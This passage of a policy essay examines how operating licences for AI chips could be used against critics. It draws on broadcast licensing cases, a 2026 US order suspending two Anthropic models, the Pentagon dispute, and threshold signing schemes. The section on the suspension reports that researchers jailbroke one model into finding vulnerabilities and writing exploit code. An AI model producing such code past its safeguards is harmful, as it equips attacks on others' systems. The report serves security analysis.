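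Frequent renewals would also leave more evidence. If a ministry were late with one license in ten, for reasons unrelated to politics, a newspaper could expect about 8 late licenses out of 84. If 30 were late, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Klubrádió had only one renewal, so no one could do this calculation for it. But the newspaper would still need other applicants' dates for comparison.

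Automatic enforcement would remove a step at which a government can fail, because a chip without a license would stop working whether or not anyone was prepared to enforce the decision. In the Philippines, by contrast, the regulator had to issue a written order, which reporters could read and compare with its earlier promises. ABS-CBN then switched off its own transmitters, but a defiant station could have kept broadcasting until the police arrived, and a regulator might hesitate to send them. In Venezuela, people were harmed only when officials and employers consulted the list and acted on it.

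The broadcasters also had other outlets. Klubrádió moved to the internet, and ABS-CBN kept its website and cable news channel. A newspaper without chip licenses could still publish, since a website needs no AI chips. In this respect, losing computing power would be less serious than losing a frequency. A company that sells AI services would be worse off than either broadcaster, because it would have no alternative inside the country.

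Foreign scrutiny might make chip licenses harder to abuse. Other governments have little reason to care who broadcasts in Budapest, but the parties to a security treaty on AI would want to know what was happening to each other's chips. They might have inspectors in the country who could check whether an accusation against a newspaper was true.

The broadcasting cases suggest that attention alone may not achieve much. Foreign media followed the ABS-CBN hearings closely, and the committee still voted 70 to 11 against the network. Hungary was under more outside supervision than most AI treaties would provide, since the European Commission was willing to sue it and the EU's court could overrule it, but the ruling still took until 2026. Under a security treaty, foreign governments might also avoid quarreling with a country over a newspaper's 24 chips if they needed its help to stop a dangerous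 AI project.

Governments also have less motive to deny licenses to most owners of AI chips than to applicants for news frequencies. Every applicant for a news frequency has something to say to the public, while most chip owners are businesses that no minister has reason to fear. Licensing officials might treat nearly all of these businesses fairly. The trade studies are the better guide for these owners, and they suggest that favoritism would more often mean better odds of a license for the government's friends than an outright ban on its enemies.

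### What famous cases leave out

This account includes Klubrádió, ABS-CBN and La Prensa because they are famous. Each is evidence that officials can use a permit against a critic, but the three cases are no basis for estimating how often this happens. Newspapers rarely report that a regulator renewed a radio license on time, so a count based on news stories would make abuse look far more common than it is.

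Court judgments and licensing records can also understate the effect of licensing on the press. A small station that gives up after waiting a year for a frequency doesn't get a judgment from the EU's Court of Justice, and stories that editors drop because their license is due for renewal don't appear in licensing records. The Philippine Commission on Human Rights said the ABS-CBN decision had a chilling effect on the press, and the president's spokesman denied it, but neither offered a measurement.

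The quantitative studies reduce this problem by including applicants who got what they wanted and voters who suffered no harm, but they do not remove it. Researchers chose Suharto's Indonesia and Chávez's Venezuela partly because people already suspected favoritism there, and a study of a fair licensing office would be harder to publish. Their results are therefore not a reliable estimate for an average country. Internet and device shutdowns raise a similar difficulty, although they require a government to cut off many people at once.

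Even a reliable rate of abuse could be misleading, because a government that wants to influence public debate needs to deny only a few licenses if it chooses the right targets. The House refused ABS-CBN's franchise and afterwards approved 85 others, a refusal rate of about 1.2 percent. That one refusal closed the broadcasting stations of one of the country's largest media companies.

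## Evidence from shutdowns ordered by governments

ABS-CBN went off the air because its franchise had expired, but a government can also order a company to switch off a working product that had needed no permit until then. The US Commerce Department did this to two AI models in June 2026, apparently by introducing a license requirement. That makes the case a close analogy for chip licensing, although the order covered models rather than chips and the people who lost access were the maker's customers.

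### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that wanted to find flaws in their own systems.

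The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed, and gave no details of the security concern. This account is Anthropic's, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

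Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone that night. Its older models kept running. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that industry insiders and policy experts reacted with disbelief.

The government could not turn the models off itself, so it needed Anthropic to do it. Anthropic did so within hours, while saying publicly that the order was wrong.

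### A license requirement with no license

The Commerce Department didn't announce which law it was using. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the usual public consultation, and the department had earlier used one to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain how the order could cover Anthropic's own staff.

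The letter that ended the shutdown supports this reading. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on June 30 that a license was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026).

If Rozenshtein is right, the government stopped the models by requiring a license that Anthropic didn't have, not by banning them. An operating license for a chip would work much the same way, except that the requirement would already be in place. The Commerce Department had to write a letter, which Anthropic could make public the same evening. A chip licensing authority could get the same result by withholding a license, without sending a letter.

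Shortly before the Commerce Department acted, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing of AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order didn't prevent the department from using an older law. A government that joined a chip treaty might likewise promise to require licenses only for dangerous projects, but the promise would offer little protection if the law let it require them more widely.

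It isn't clear that the older law allowed the restrictions. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it, and Rozenshtein doubts that such use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The restrictions ended after 18 days, leaving the question unresolved.

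### An order aimed at foreigners that stopped everyone

The order stopped only two of Anthropic's models, but it was much less selective about people. Americans lost access because the company couldn't tell them from other users.

Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the officials' "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included" (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*). Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, called the order a "very blunt instrument." Swire may be right, but everyone would also have lost access if officials had not asked whether Anthropic could sort its users by nationality.

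The order's bluntness created problems for the government. Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking it to restore the models, because people who repair software were using them too. Mozilla had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with an earlier version of Mythos. Foreign governments were also alarmed. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the EU's most senior digital official went to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but did not get it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

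These costs probably helped to keep the shutdown short. A ministry that withheld licenses from one newspaper's 24 chips would face few of them. A chip registry would also give it the information that Anthropic lacked. More precise targeting would do less harm to bystanders, but it would also leave fewer people with a reason to object.

### Punishment or haste

The government acted on a report about a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Sacks, the administration acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied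 it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to invent a flaw.

Anthropic answered that the flaw was real but trivial. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models. The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new models.

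Such a standard would let the government truthfully accuse any developer it chose. Similarly, if half the operators had missed a filing deadline, a ministry could choose which of them to accuse. R Street, an American think tank, asked whether the government now had a kill switch for AI laboratories "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim."

People who saw the order as punishment could point to the administration's long feud with Anthropic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a security risk. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, described the June order as a further step in the administration's "war on Anthropic." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth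 publicly celebrated the order, but this is weaker evidence of a punitive motive than it may seem, because a different department issued it.

Reiners calls the shutdown a "kneejerk response" to the alleged jailbreak and says that export controls were the only tool the administration had. However, Reiners is responding to Europeans who feared that Washington meant to coerce its allies. Even if the administration did not intend to coerce Europe, it could still have wanted to hurt Anthropic.

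The order itself is better evidence for haste. It could have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw, which makes little sense as a security measure and would be odd in a carefully planned punishment. OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the administration, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic had also advertised how dangerous the underlying model could be, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company shouldn't have been surprised when the government believed it.

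Dean Ball, a former administration official who had joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery." The public evidence doesn't settle the question. Both explanations could be partly true, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic would have been more inclined to believe the worst about its model. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know how the same officials reacted to equally serious flaws in other companies' models.

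### How the models came back

Access returned in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 the department dropped the license requirement for both models, and ordinary users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

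Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models, create teams for shared government priorities, and supply computing power for government tests and research.

The filter looks like a condition for lifting the restrictions, because officials had told Anthropic they would end once it met the officials' security concerns. The other promises are harder to interpret. Anthropic says they partly continued work it was already doing, but it made them while its best products were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government that can restore a service as easily as it stopped it negotiates from a strong position. In this case, the main concession did at least concern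 the alleged danger.

The first stage also let the government choose who got service back early, and it sensibly chose companies that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. But a ministry that stopped every data center in a country after a real security scare could restore service one group at a time and put a hostile newspaper in the last group. The newspaper would find it hard to complain, because the shutdown had applied to everyone and was visibly ending.

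### The Pentagon and the supply-chain label

The earlier dispute began over a contract under which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts. Talks failed, and on February 27, 2026, Hegseth publicly told the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label is for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems, and officials normally reserve it for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

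The Pentagon gave formal notice on March 4. It then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Claude kept working for everyone else. The Pentagon acted as a customer, refusing to buy and pressing its suppliers to refuse too, so this resembles a shutdown less than the June order does, although it was aimed at one named company.

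The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic could alter Claude to refuse military tasks that the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, took this seriously and described the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government therefore penalized Anthropic in March partly because its models might stop working, then ordered the company in June to stop two of them. These positions are compatible if the government's real objection was to someone else being able to stop the models.

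Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It argued that the Pentagon was retaliating against it for these views, and said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. It also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months despite suspecting it of sabotage.

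### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts disagreed.

| Measure | Outcome in court |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic | Blocked by a federal judge in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked by the same judge |
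| Designation under a defense procurement law | Struck down by the same judge on August 27, 2026 |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Upheld by the federal appeals court in Washington on September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished a critic. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

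The Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage," "manipulate" and "deny," and the judges disagreed about whether these imply bad intentions. The majority thought they didn't, and held that the label depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the act as a defense against hostile and deceptive suppliers. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonably restrictive.

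CCIA, a technology industry association, supported Anthropic in the case, so its alarm about the ruling is unsurprising, but Henderson had no such interest. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

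On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

A law implementing an AI treaty would probably be a national-security law, and a ministry accused of selective denial would ask its judges for the deference the Pentagon received in Washington. The newspaper would want a judge like Lin, who compared the government's stated fear with its conduct. Lin could do this because there were public statements and records of continued dealings. If the ministry had only let a license lapse, a judge might have no such evidence to compare.

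The court's pace is also discouraging. On March 11, Anthropic asked the Washington court to suspend the designation during the case, and the judges refused 28 days later, on April 8. They gave their final ruling 200 days after Anthropic filed the case, although they had agreed to hurry. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so at that pace the models would have been back before the judges ruled on an emergency request. For a newspaper with 30-day chip licenses, 200 days would cover more than six renewal periods.

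Courts can act faster than this. In the California case, Anthropic won an order suspending the sanctions before the final ruling. The Washington judges refused to suspend them because they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. A newspaper with 24 idle chips would lose far less money, so its lawyers would have to persuade the court to consider freedom of the press as well.

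### When a company obeys

Anthropic carried out the June order at once, although it disagreed with it. It had little choice, because it had its headquarters in San Francisco, held federal contracts and planned to sell shares. A company that needs a government's permission to operate would find it hard to defy a legal order from that government, even if only the company can physically turn the machines off. Foreign keyholders with no business in the host country could refuse more easily, but governments can put pressure on them in other ways.

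Anthropic did resist demands that weren't legal orders. It rejected the Pentagon's contract terms and lost the Pentagon's business, and it reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 when the administration asked. OpenAI agreed to a similar request about GPT-5.6. Two companies, both unusually rich, are too few to show which response is more common.

Anthropic was also defending its own products and principles, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. A cloud provider pressured to drop one small customer would have much less reason to resist.

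The June shutdown also passed down a chain of companies. Amazon's cloud unit said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions," LBC reported. Amazon's customers were not in a dispute with the Commerce Department, which had targeted foreigners as a group rather than any particular user. They learned from Amazon, which had been told by Anthropic, that they had lost a model they relied on. A newspaper that rents its computing power would be at the end of a similar chain.

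## Whether international custody of the keys would prevent selective denial

A keyholder abroad could refuse a government's order more easily than Anthropic could. If foreign or international keyholders had to sign the licenses for a country's chips, a ministry that wanted to stop a newspaper would need help from people it doesn't employ. Some signing rules would strongly protect the newspaper, but others would make it more likely to lose its licenses than if the ministry had kept the key.

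### Splitting a signing key

Several keyholders can share a signing key so that none of them can use it alone, which cryptographers call a threshold signature scheme. Each of n keyholders has a share of the key, and any t of them (the signature threshold) can produce a valid signature together, but fewer than t can't. *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project page of the US standards agency NIST, describes the aim as distributing trust, because the key stays secret even if an attacker corrupts some of the keyholders.

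The usual method relies on school geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to sign. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each keyholder one point on it: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. For a threshold of three the line becomes a parabola, and in general it is a curve of degree t − 1. (Real keys are enormous numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime.)

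The keyholders can use the key without putting it back together. If keyholders 1 and 3 sign, the first multiplies its share by 1.5 and the third multiplies its share by −0.5, and the results add up to 15 − 8 = 7. Each can do this while computing its own part of the signature, so nobody else sees its share. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, sets out a full procedure. A coordinator picks the signers, collects a one-time commitment from each, and then sends them the message. The signers return their parts of the signature, and the coordinator adds them together.

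The finished signature looks as if one person had made it, so a chip needs only one public key to check it. This is convenient for the manufacturer, though FROST produces a different type of signature from the one Petrie's security blocks check, so the circuit or the protocol would have to change. A threshold signature doesn't show which keyholders signed, and a user without a license can't tell from a missing signature who refused. Connolly and colleagues' protocol can identify a participant who sends a faulty part, but it leaves each application to detect participants who don't respond.

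A trusted dealer can generate the key and distribute the shares, or the keyholders can generate it jointly. A dealer who kept a copy could license anyone, so states that distrust each other would presumably insist on joint generation. The technology is usable but young; in January 2026 NIST (2026) was still inviting cryptographers to submit threshold schemes as reference material.

### How many refusals block a license

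Suppose r of the n keyholders refuse to sign. The remaining n − r can still issue the license if there are at least t of them. They fall short when n − r is less than t, which means when r is at least n − t + 1. It therefore takes n − t + 1 refusals to block a license. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, three refusals block it. With a threshold of five, one is enough. (Aarne and Petrie, discussing votes on new rules for chips, give the blocking number as n − k, with k as the threshold, which is one too few.)

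If t of n keyholders must sign each license, wrongly issuing one takes t keyholders and wrongly denying one takes n − t + 1. Petrie recommends several signers because a higher threshold helps against theft, but each additional required signer lowers by one the number of hostile keyholders needed to block the newspaper's license. A treaty that makes it harder to license a violator therefore makes it easier to deny a harmless user. NIST describes threshold schemes in general as a trade-off between security properties such as secrecy and availability, which for a newspaper means getting its license.

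Suppose there are five keyholders, and the newspaper has annoyed several governments. Each keyholder has a 0.2 probability of refusing to sign for political reasons, independently of the others. If the license needs one signature, it is denied only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.00032. If it needs three, it is denied if at least three refuse, and the probability is 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.00032, or about 0.058. If it needs all five, a single refusal blocks it, and the probability of denial is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67.

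The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the applicant is a real violator and that each keyholder has a 0.2 probability of signing anyway, out of friendship or carelessness.

| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Refusals that block a license | Chance that a harmless user is denied | Chance that a violator gets a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00032 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0067 | 0.26 |
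| 3 | 3 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.00032 |

A single national authority with the same prejudice would deny the newspaper with a probability of 0.2. Giving the key to five states makes denial more likely than that if four or five of them must sign.

These are the chances for one renewal. If licenses are monthly and the keyholders make a new, independent decision each time, the chance of at least one denial in a year is about 0.4 percent under the one-signature rule and 51 percent under the three-signature rule. But a keyholder who refused one month would probably refuse the next, so denials would be fewer but longer.

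More keyholders help if most of them are fair. With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, the chance of denial at each renewal falls to 0.020. But some publications offend nearly everyone in power, for example by printing leaked files on politicians' offshore accounts. If each keyholder refuses with a probability of 0.6, the probability of denial under a three-of-five rule is 0.68, which is worse for the newspaper than relying on a single keyholder. Requiring only one signature from the five keeps the probability at 0.078.

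### One signature or all of them

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest the rule in the first row, under which chips would accept an operating license from any one of a set of major states. Nobody could then disable a user's chips unless all those states agreed.

The states could do this without splitting a key. Each could have its own, and the chip would store several public keys and accept a license that matched any of them. The license would show which state had signed it, so the others could at least complain to a careless signer. They might not be able to remove that state's key from the chip, because in Petrie's 2025 design the public keys are part of the circuit.

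The drawback of the rule is that one lenient state can license a real violator. That state might be an ally of the violator's government, want the business, or be the host itself. If the host government is one of the approved signers, it can license its own secret project even if every other state refuses. The rule would also make the missing chips problem worse, because other states could trust that "lost" chips were idle only if every approved signer could show that it had licensed none of them. A treaty could require the signature to come from a state other than the host, but then each chip would need a reliable way to determine which country it was in.

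People who mainly fear a catastrophe will find this unacceptable. If one unlicensed training run could end in disaster, a 0.67 chance of licensing a violator is far worse than a newspaper losing its transcription software. If the treaty restricts only a few very large projects, inspectors could watch those directly, and a generous rule for everyone else would do less damage.

A rule that requires every keyholder to sign each license gives each of them a veto over every user. States might want such a rule for reasons unrelated to the press. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute through operating licenses. They expect that blocs would rarely use this veto. It would give a state that is falling behind in AI some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share technology without threatening a war. This could make the great powers safer, but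 any government in the group that took offense at a small publisher could also block that publisher's chips.

Aarne and Petrie want all the major states to approve any new restriction that the chips enforce. Requiring unanimity there protects users, because no restriction can be added until every major state agrees. Requiring it for operating licenses would have the opposite effect, because the chip needs a license to run and any one state could stop it by refusing to approve one. Negotiators who assume that consensus always prevents abuse could easily extend the requirement from restrictions to licenses.

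A veto over chip use is less dangerous if it covers fewer uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for allied states, would use multiple signatures to control who can begin a frontier training run, which produces a model at the leading edge. A newspaper running a finished model wouldn't need those signatures. The risk of selective denial returns if the same states must also sign before a chip can do ordinary work.

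### When the keyholders take the host's word

The table assumes that keyholders make up their own minds. Suppose instead that four of them know nothing about the newspaper, so they ask the host government and follow its advice. Either all five then sign or none do, depending on the host's answer. The chance of denial is therefore the chance that the host wants a denial, which is 0.2, whether the threshold is one, three or five.

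Even occasional deference to the host greatly raises the chance of denial. If the others follow the host in one case out of ten and decide independently in the rest, the chance of denial under the one-signature rule is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 0.020. That is more than 60 times the figure in the table. Treaty drafters could therefore achieve more by giving the keyholders their own source of information than by negotiating the threshold.

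Keyholders would have good reasons to defer to the applicant's government. An official abroad might receive a request for 24 chips from a newspaper she has never heard of, along with a note from its government saying that the newspaper may have an undeclared server. She can't visit the server room to check. She would be helping a violator if she signed and the note was true, whereas very few people would blame her if she wrongly refused and the newspaper went without the chips for a month.

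A keyholder would have too many requests to read. In Petrie's example, a million chips would need 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Only software could sign at that rate. It would presumably check each request against a list of approved operators, and whoever could remove a name from the list would have more power than most of the keyholders. If the host government maintains the list for its own country, the keyholders abroad would only be carrying out that government's decisions.

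Independent evidence could reduce this dependence. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that issue verifiable receipts for their work. An owner could combine these receipts to show that the chips' whole capacity went to permitted jobs and that no forbidden training run took place. If the newspaper could send this proof directly to the keyholders, they wouldn't have to ask the ministry what the chips had done. The proof would refute a false claim about those 24 chips, but not one about a hidden server, since receipts cover only the chips that produce them. It also wouldn't help if the ministry said that the newspaper was using lawful results for a crime.

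International inspectors could check for the server if they could visit without the ministry's invitation, but they would probably leave sites as small as the newspaper's for the host country to inspect.

### What stays in the host country

Even well-informed and independent keyholders can act only on requests that reach them. A national office would probably forward the requests, as under the MIRI draft, and it could leave out the newspaper's request. The keyholders' records would then show no sign of a dispute.

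The office could also interfere less visibly if it acted as coordinator in a protocol like FROST, where the coordinator decides which keyholders to ask. If three signatures were required, the office could ask exactly three keyholders and include one that always refuses this newspaper. The signing would then fail even though the other four keyholders were willing to sign. Connolly and colleagues note that keyholders can run the protocol without a single coordinator, but it would be even simpler to let operators choose which keyholders to ask.

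Even if an operator can request licenses directly from a custodian abroad, the host government could block its connection to the custodian's servers. The messages are small, so a determined newspaper could exchange them by courier or satellite link instead. Renewing the licenses for 24 chips this way every month would be laborious, and it would probably be illegal in the countries where it was most necessary.

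The host also has powers that don't involve the keys. A foreign keyholder needs to know that it is dealing with a lawful company, and the host runs the company register. If the registrar strikes the newspaper off for a late filing, the keyholders will have to either refuse a license or issue one to an organization that doesn't legally exist. They could ignore the register, but a treaty body that disregarded national company law would be unpopular with its members.

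Cutting off an operator's electricity is cruder than denying a license, and it works at once. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a state could, among other measures, restrict power and internet access for operators who break its chip-tracking rules. They intend this as enforcement, but a ministry could misuse it just as it could misuse a license. In Petrie's 2025 design, even a brief power cut would wipe out the chips' remaining allowance, so a government could force an early renewal at any time.

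The host government can also deny access to the chips through the building that houses them. A fire inspector can close the building, or a landlord with public contracts can end the lease. If the government chose the facility, officials can keep the newspaper's technicians out.

Finally, the host can expel the custodian. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. A signing key held abroad would still work after an expulsion, so the keyholders could go on licensing the newspaper. But without inspectors they could no longer verify compliance, and the treaty might then require them to stop licensing anyone in the country. In that case, the newspaper's chips would stop along with the ministry's. Expulsion would then at least harm a government that depended on AI.

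Custody abroad would still make a difference if operators could apply directly to the foreign keyholders. The ministry could no longer stop the chips by leaving a letter unanswered. It would have to cut the power, close the building or dissolve the company, and each of these is a dated decision by a named official, of a kind courts have long dealt with. The foreign keyholders would also have records of when the newspaper applied and when it got its answer, whereas a ministry at home could keep such records to itself. This would help most in countries where judges or voters can still punish the government.

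### Licenses for a state and licenses for an operator

None of this applies if the custodian deals only with states. Under bulk licensing, the custodian might approve 100,000 chips for a country each month and let the government divide them. If the government leaves out the newspaper's 24 chips, the custodian can't correct this, because it has already granted everything the country asked for. It could threaten to withhold the next batch, but withholding it would punish the owners of the other 99,976 chips.

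Bulk licensing is easy to build. In Petrie's 2024 design, the custodian could sign a month's supply of license files and send them to the ministry, which would choose which ones to pass on. The 2025 design doesn't allow licenses to be signed in advance, so the custodian could instead sign a one-month certificate for a national key, and the chips would accept any license signed with a key that had a current certificate. A chain of signatures would run from an international body to each chip, but the ministry would still decide who got a license.

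Direct licensing bypasses the ministry, but the custodian then has to know thousands of operators, check their identities in dozens of languages, and answer them before their allowances run out. States would also object to a foreign office corresponding with their companies about sensitive equipment. Bulk licensing is therefore easier to run and more diplomatic, but it gives the newspaper no protection. A treaty could use bulk licensing for routine renewals and let an operator apply directly if the ministry had not answered within a week. The custodian would then have to examine only the disputed cases.

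The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan is a working example of international custody for states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, about enough for the core of one large power reactor. Its board approved the reserve in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A member state may buy from the reserve if its supply of fuel for a nuclear power plant has been interrupted and it can't get fuel any other way. The state must also have a full inspection agreement in force, and the agency must have no open concerns that nuclear material has gone missing.

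The reserve exists because states feared that a supplier might cut off their fuel for political reasons. The board set the conditions for supply in advance and left the director-general to apply them, so a country's rivals don't vote on whether it receives fuel. An international chip custodian could copy this arrangement.

But only governments can buy from the IAEA's fuel reserve. If a government cut off one electricity company's fuel because its owner had financed the opposition, the company could not apply to the IAEA, and the agency would not count this as an interruption in supply. A chip treaty modeled on the reserve would likewise protect countries from their suppliers, but not companies from their own governments.

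Cutting off uranium would also take longer to have an effect than cutting off chip licenses. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and a utility can store more. Once it has the fuel, it needs no further message from the IAEA to use it. A chip license expires in days or weeks, and the 2025 design doesn't allow a reserve of licenses.

### The keys to the internet's root zone

Another precedent is the internet's root zone, which uses actual signing keys and has keyholders from several countries. The root zone is the top of the internet's address system and directs computers to the records for endings such as .com and .ru. A chain of signatures shows that its data is genuine. According to *Inside the Room*, published by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, a master key signs a second key, which signs the zone's data.

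Staff use the master key at ceremonies, typically four a year, with outside experts present. IANA, the part of ICANN's work that includes the root zone, describes two roles for these experts in its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. Cryptographic officers help activate the device that stores the key and watch the proceedings. Recovery key shareholders guard the smart cards that can decrypt a backup. Three of a site's seven officers are enough to activate the device, so by the formula above, five would have to stay away to prevent a ceremony. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a shareholder from Trinidad and Tobago and reserves from countries including Morocco and the Netherlands.

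The ceremonies are also held early enough to leave time to fix problems. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) took place on April 30 and dealt with the second key for the quarter that began in July. The next, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), took place on August 12 for the quarter that began in October. If an officer had refused to take part in either, there would have been at least seven weeks to find another. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies live, so a refusal would be hard to explain away as a communication failure.

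In 2022 ICANN received a request for selective denial against a whole country. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fedorov (2022), the Ukrainian minister for digital transformation, asked it to impose strict sanctions on Russia through the domain name system. Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, according to The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand*. It also asked ICANN to help revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused, writing that the organization had "no sanction-levying authority."

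ICANN refused Ukraine's request to delete .ru in the first week of Russia's full-scale invasion, when agreeing would have been popular in much of the world. This is evidence that an international custodian can resist political pressure to cut people off, but the split custody of the key had little to do with the refusal. PTI, an ICANN affiliate, receives and validates requests to change the zone's contents, and a separate company carries them out, according to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). The outside experts who share custody help sign one key each quarter and have no vote on .ru. If ICANN had agreed to delete it, they could not have kept it in the zone, and refusing to sign would eventually have broken the checks for every country.

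An earlier plan also separated control of the key from authority over changes to the zone. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a one-page diagram that the US Commerce Department published in 2008, would have split the master key itself among several operators and required a minimum number of them to use it. A single administrator would still have authorized each change. Splitting a key protects only what the keyholders sign, and they did not sign decisions about individual users under either arrangement.

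ICANN could also refuse more easily than a chip custodian could, because its job is to keep domain names working and nobody had given it the task of punishing anyone. The custodian of an AI treaty would have to cut off violators, so it could not claim to lack the authority to impose sanctions. It would have to investigate each accusation and decide whether to believe it.

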